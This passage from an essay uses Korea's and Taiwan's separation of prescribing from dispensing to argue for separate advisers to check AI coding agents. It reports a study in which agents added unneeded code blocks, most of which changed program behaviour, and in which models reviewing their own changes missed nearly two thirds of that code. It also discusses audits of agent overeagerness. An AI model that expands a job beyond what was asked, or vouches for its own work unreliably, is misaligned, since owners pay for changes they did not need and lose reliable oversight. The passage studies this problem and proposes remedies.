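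On a standard set of Python tasks, about 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded on average, compared with about 14% of human developers' blocks. The agents did worse than the developers under another check, which also counts a block as needed if it changes the program's behaviour in the same way as the developer's own fix. Unneeded code can be harmful, since 89% of the agents' unneeded blocks changed what the program did.

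Goel and colleagues then asked each model to justify every block of its finished change and drop any it couldn't justify. They compared this with a program that removed a block whenever the available tests still passed without it. The program could handle only 2,495 of the changes, so the two columns cover different samples.

| | Model reviews its own work | Program uses the available tests |
|---|---|---|
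| Share of unneeded blocks found | 35.5% | 67.3% |
| Share of removed blocks that were unneeded | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Changes that still worked afterwards | 98.2% | 89.1% |

When a model reviews its own work, the arrangement is much like having an adviser who is a copy of the executor. The model missed nearly two thirds of the unneeded code when it did this. A different model might find more, but Goel and colleagues didn't test that. The program found more than the model did because it measured the effect of each block, but it also removed code whose purpose the tests didn't cover. A reviewer might do better than either by using the tests to find suspicious blocks and then asking a second model only about those.

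This kind of review comes too late for the shop owner, because it can find an unnecessary function in stage four of the rebuild only after she has ordered all six stages. The adviser has to compare the whole rebuild with the caching option before the executor starts. A reviewer can then check whether the executor keeps to the list. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes one way to study this, in which a model takes over the user's part in an existing conversation and observes what the agent does when it isn't pressured.

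### What separation costs

The cost of a second diagnosis decides which jobs are worth separating. Suppose that it costs d dollars, that the job costs P dollars, that a share u of such jobs is unneeded, and that the adviser catches a share v of those. The diagnosis pays for itself if

u·v·P > d.

If one job in ten is unneeded and the adviser catches a third of those, roughly as the models did with their own code, a one-dollar diagnosis is worthwhile for any job that costs more than 30 dollars. It saves 100 dollars on average on a 3,000-dollar rebuild, but costs more than it saves on a two-dollar headline change. The threshold is higher if we also count the harm done when the adviser blocks a job that the owner needs.

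A second diagnosis is much quicker for a website than for a patient, but an adviser from another company lacks the context that the executor has gathered. The owner can share the logs, but they may contain her customers' addresses and orders, so it would be safer to give the adviser a copy of the site with that data removed.

Strict separation could do more harm in software than in clinics, because repairing a website is often the best way to diagnose it. A doctor can diagnose an infection without selling the antibiotic, and the Taiwanese data showed no evidence that owning a pharmacy made treatment of respiratory infections, diabetes or hypertension more efficient. But switching on a website's caching is the quickest way to find out whether the lack of it was the problem, so a rule that kept the adviser from touching anything would make its advice worse. The adviser should be free to try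 small, reversible repairs on a copy of the site, as long as it earns nothing extra from them.

Consulting an outside adviser before every edit would also delay a coding agent so much that it would be nearly useless. The agent should consult one only before starting a job that isn't on the list or that costs more than a limit the owner has set.

Many owners would still rather deal with one assistant that does everything. Their assistant could consult the outside adviser and show them both opinions in the same window. But the company that provides the assistant shouldn't choose the adviser, because it would have a reason to pick one that approves a lot of work.

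Somebody also has to pay for the advice. Korean doctors had used their income from drugs to make up for low consultation fees. If an assistant's company can't earn anything from the work the assistant recommends, it has to charge for the diagnosis, and owners who are used to free answers may refuse to pay 20 dollars for one. The company will then be tempted to give the advice away and take a referral fee instead.
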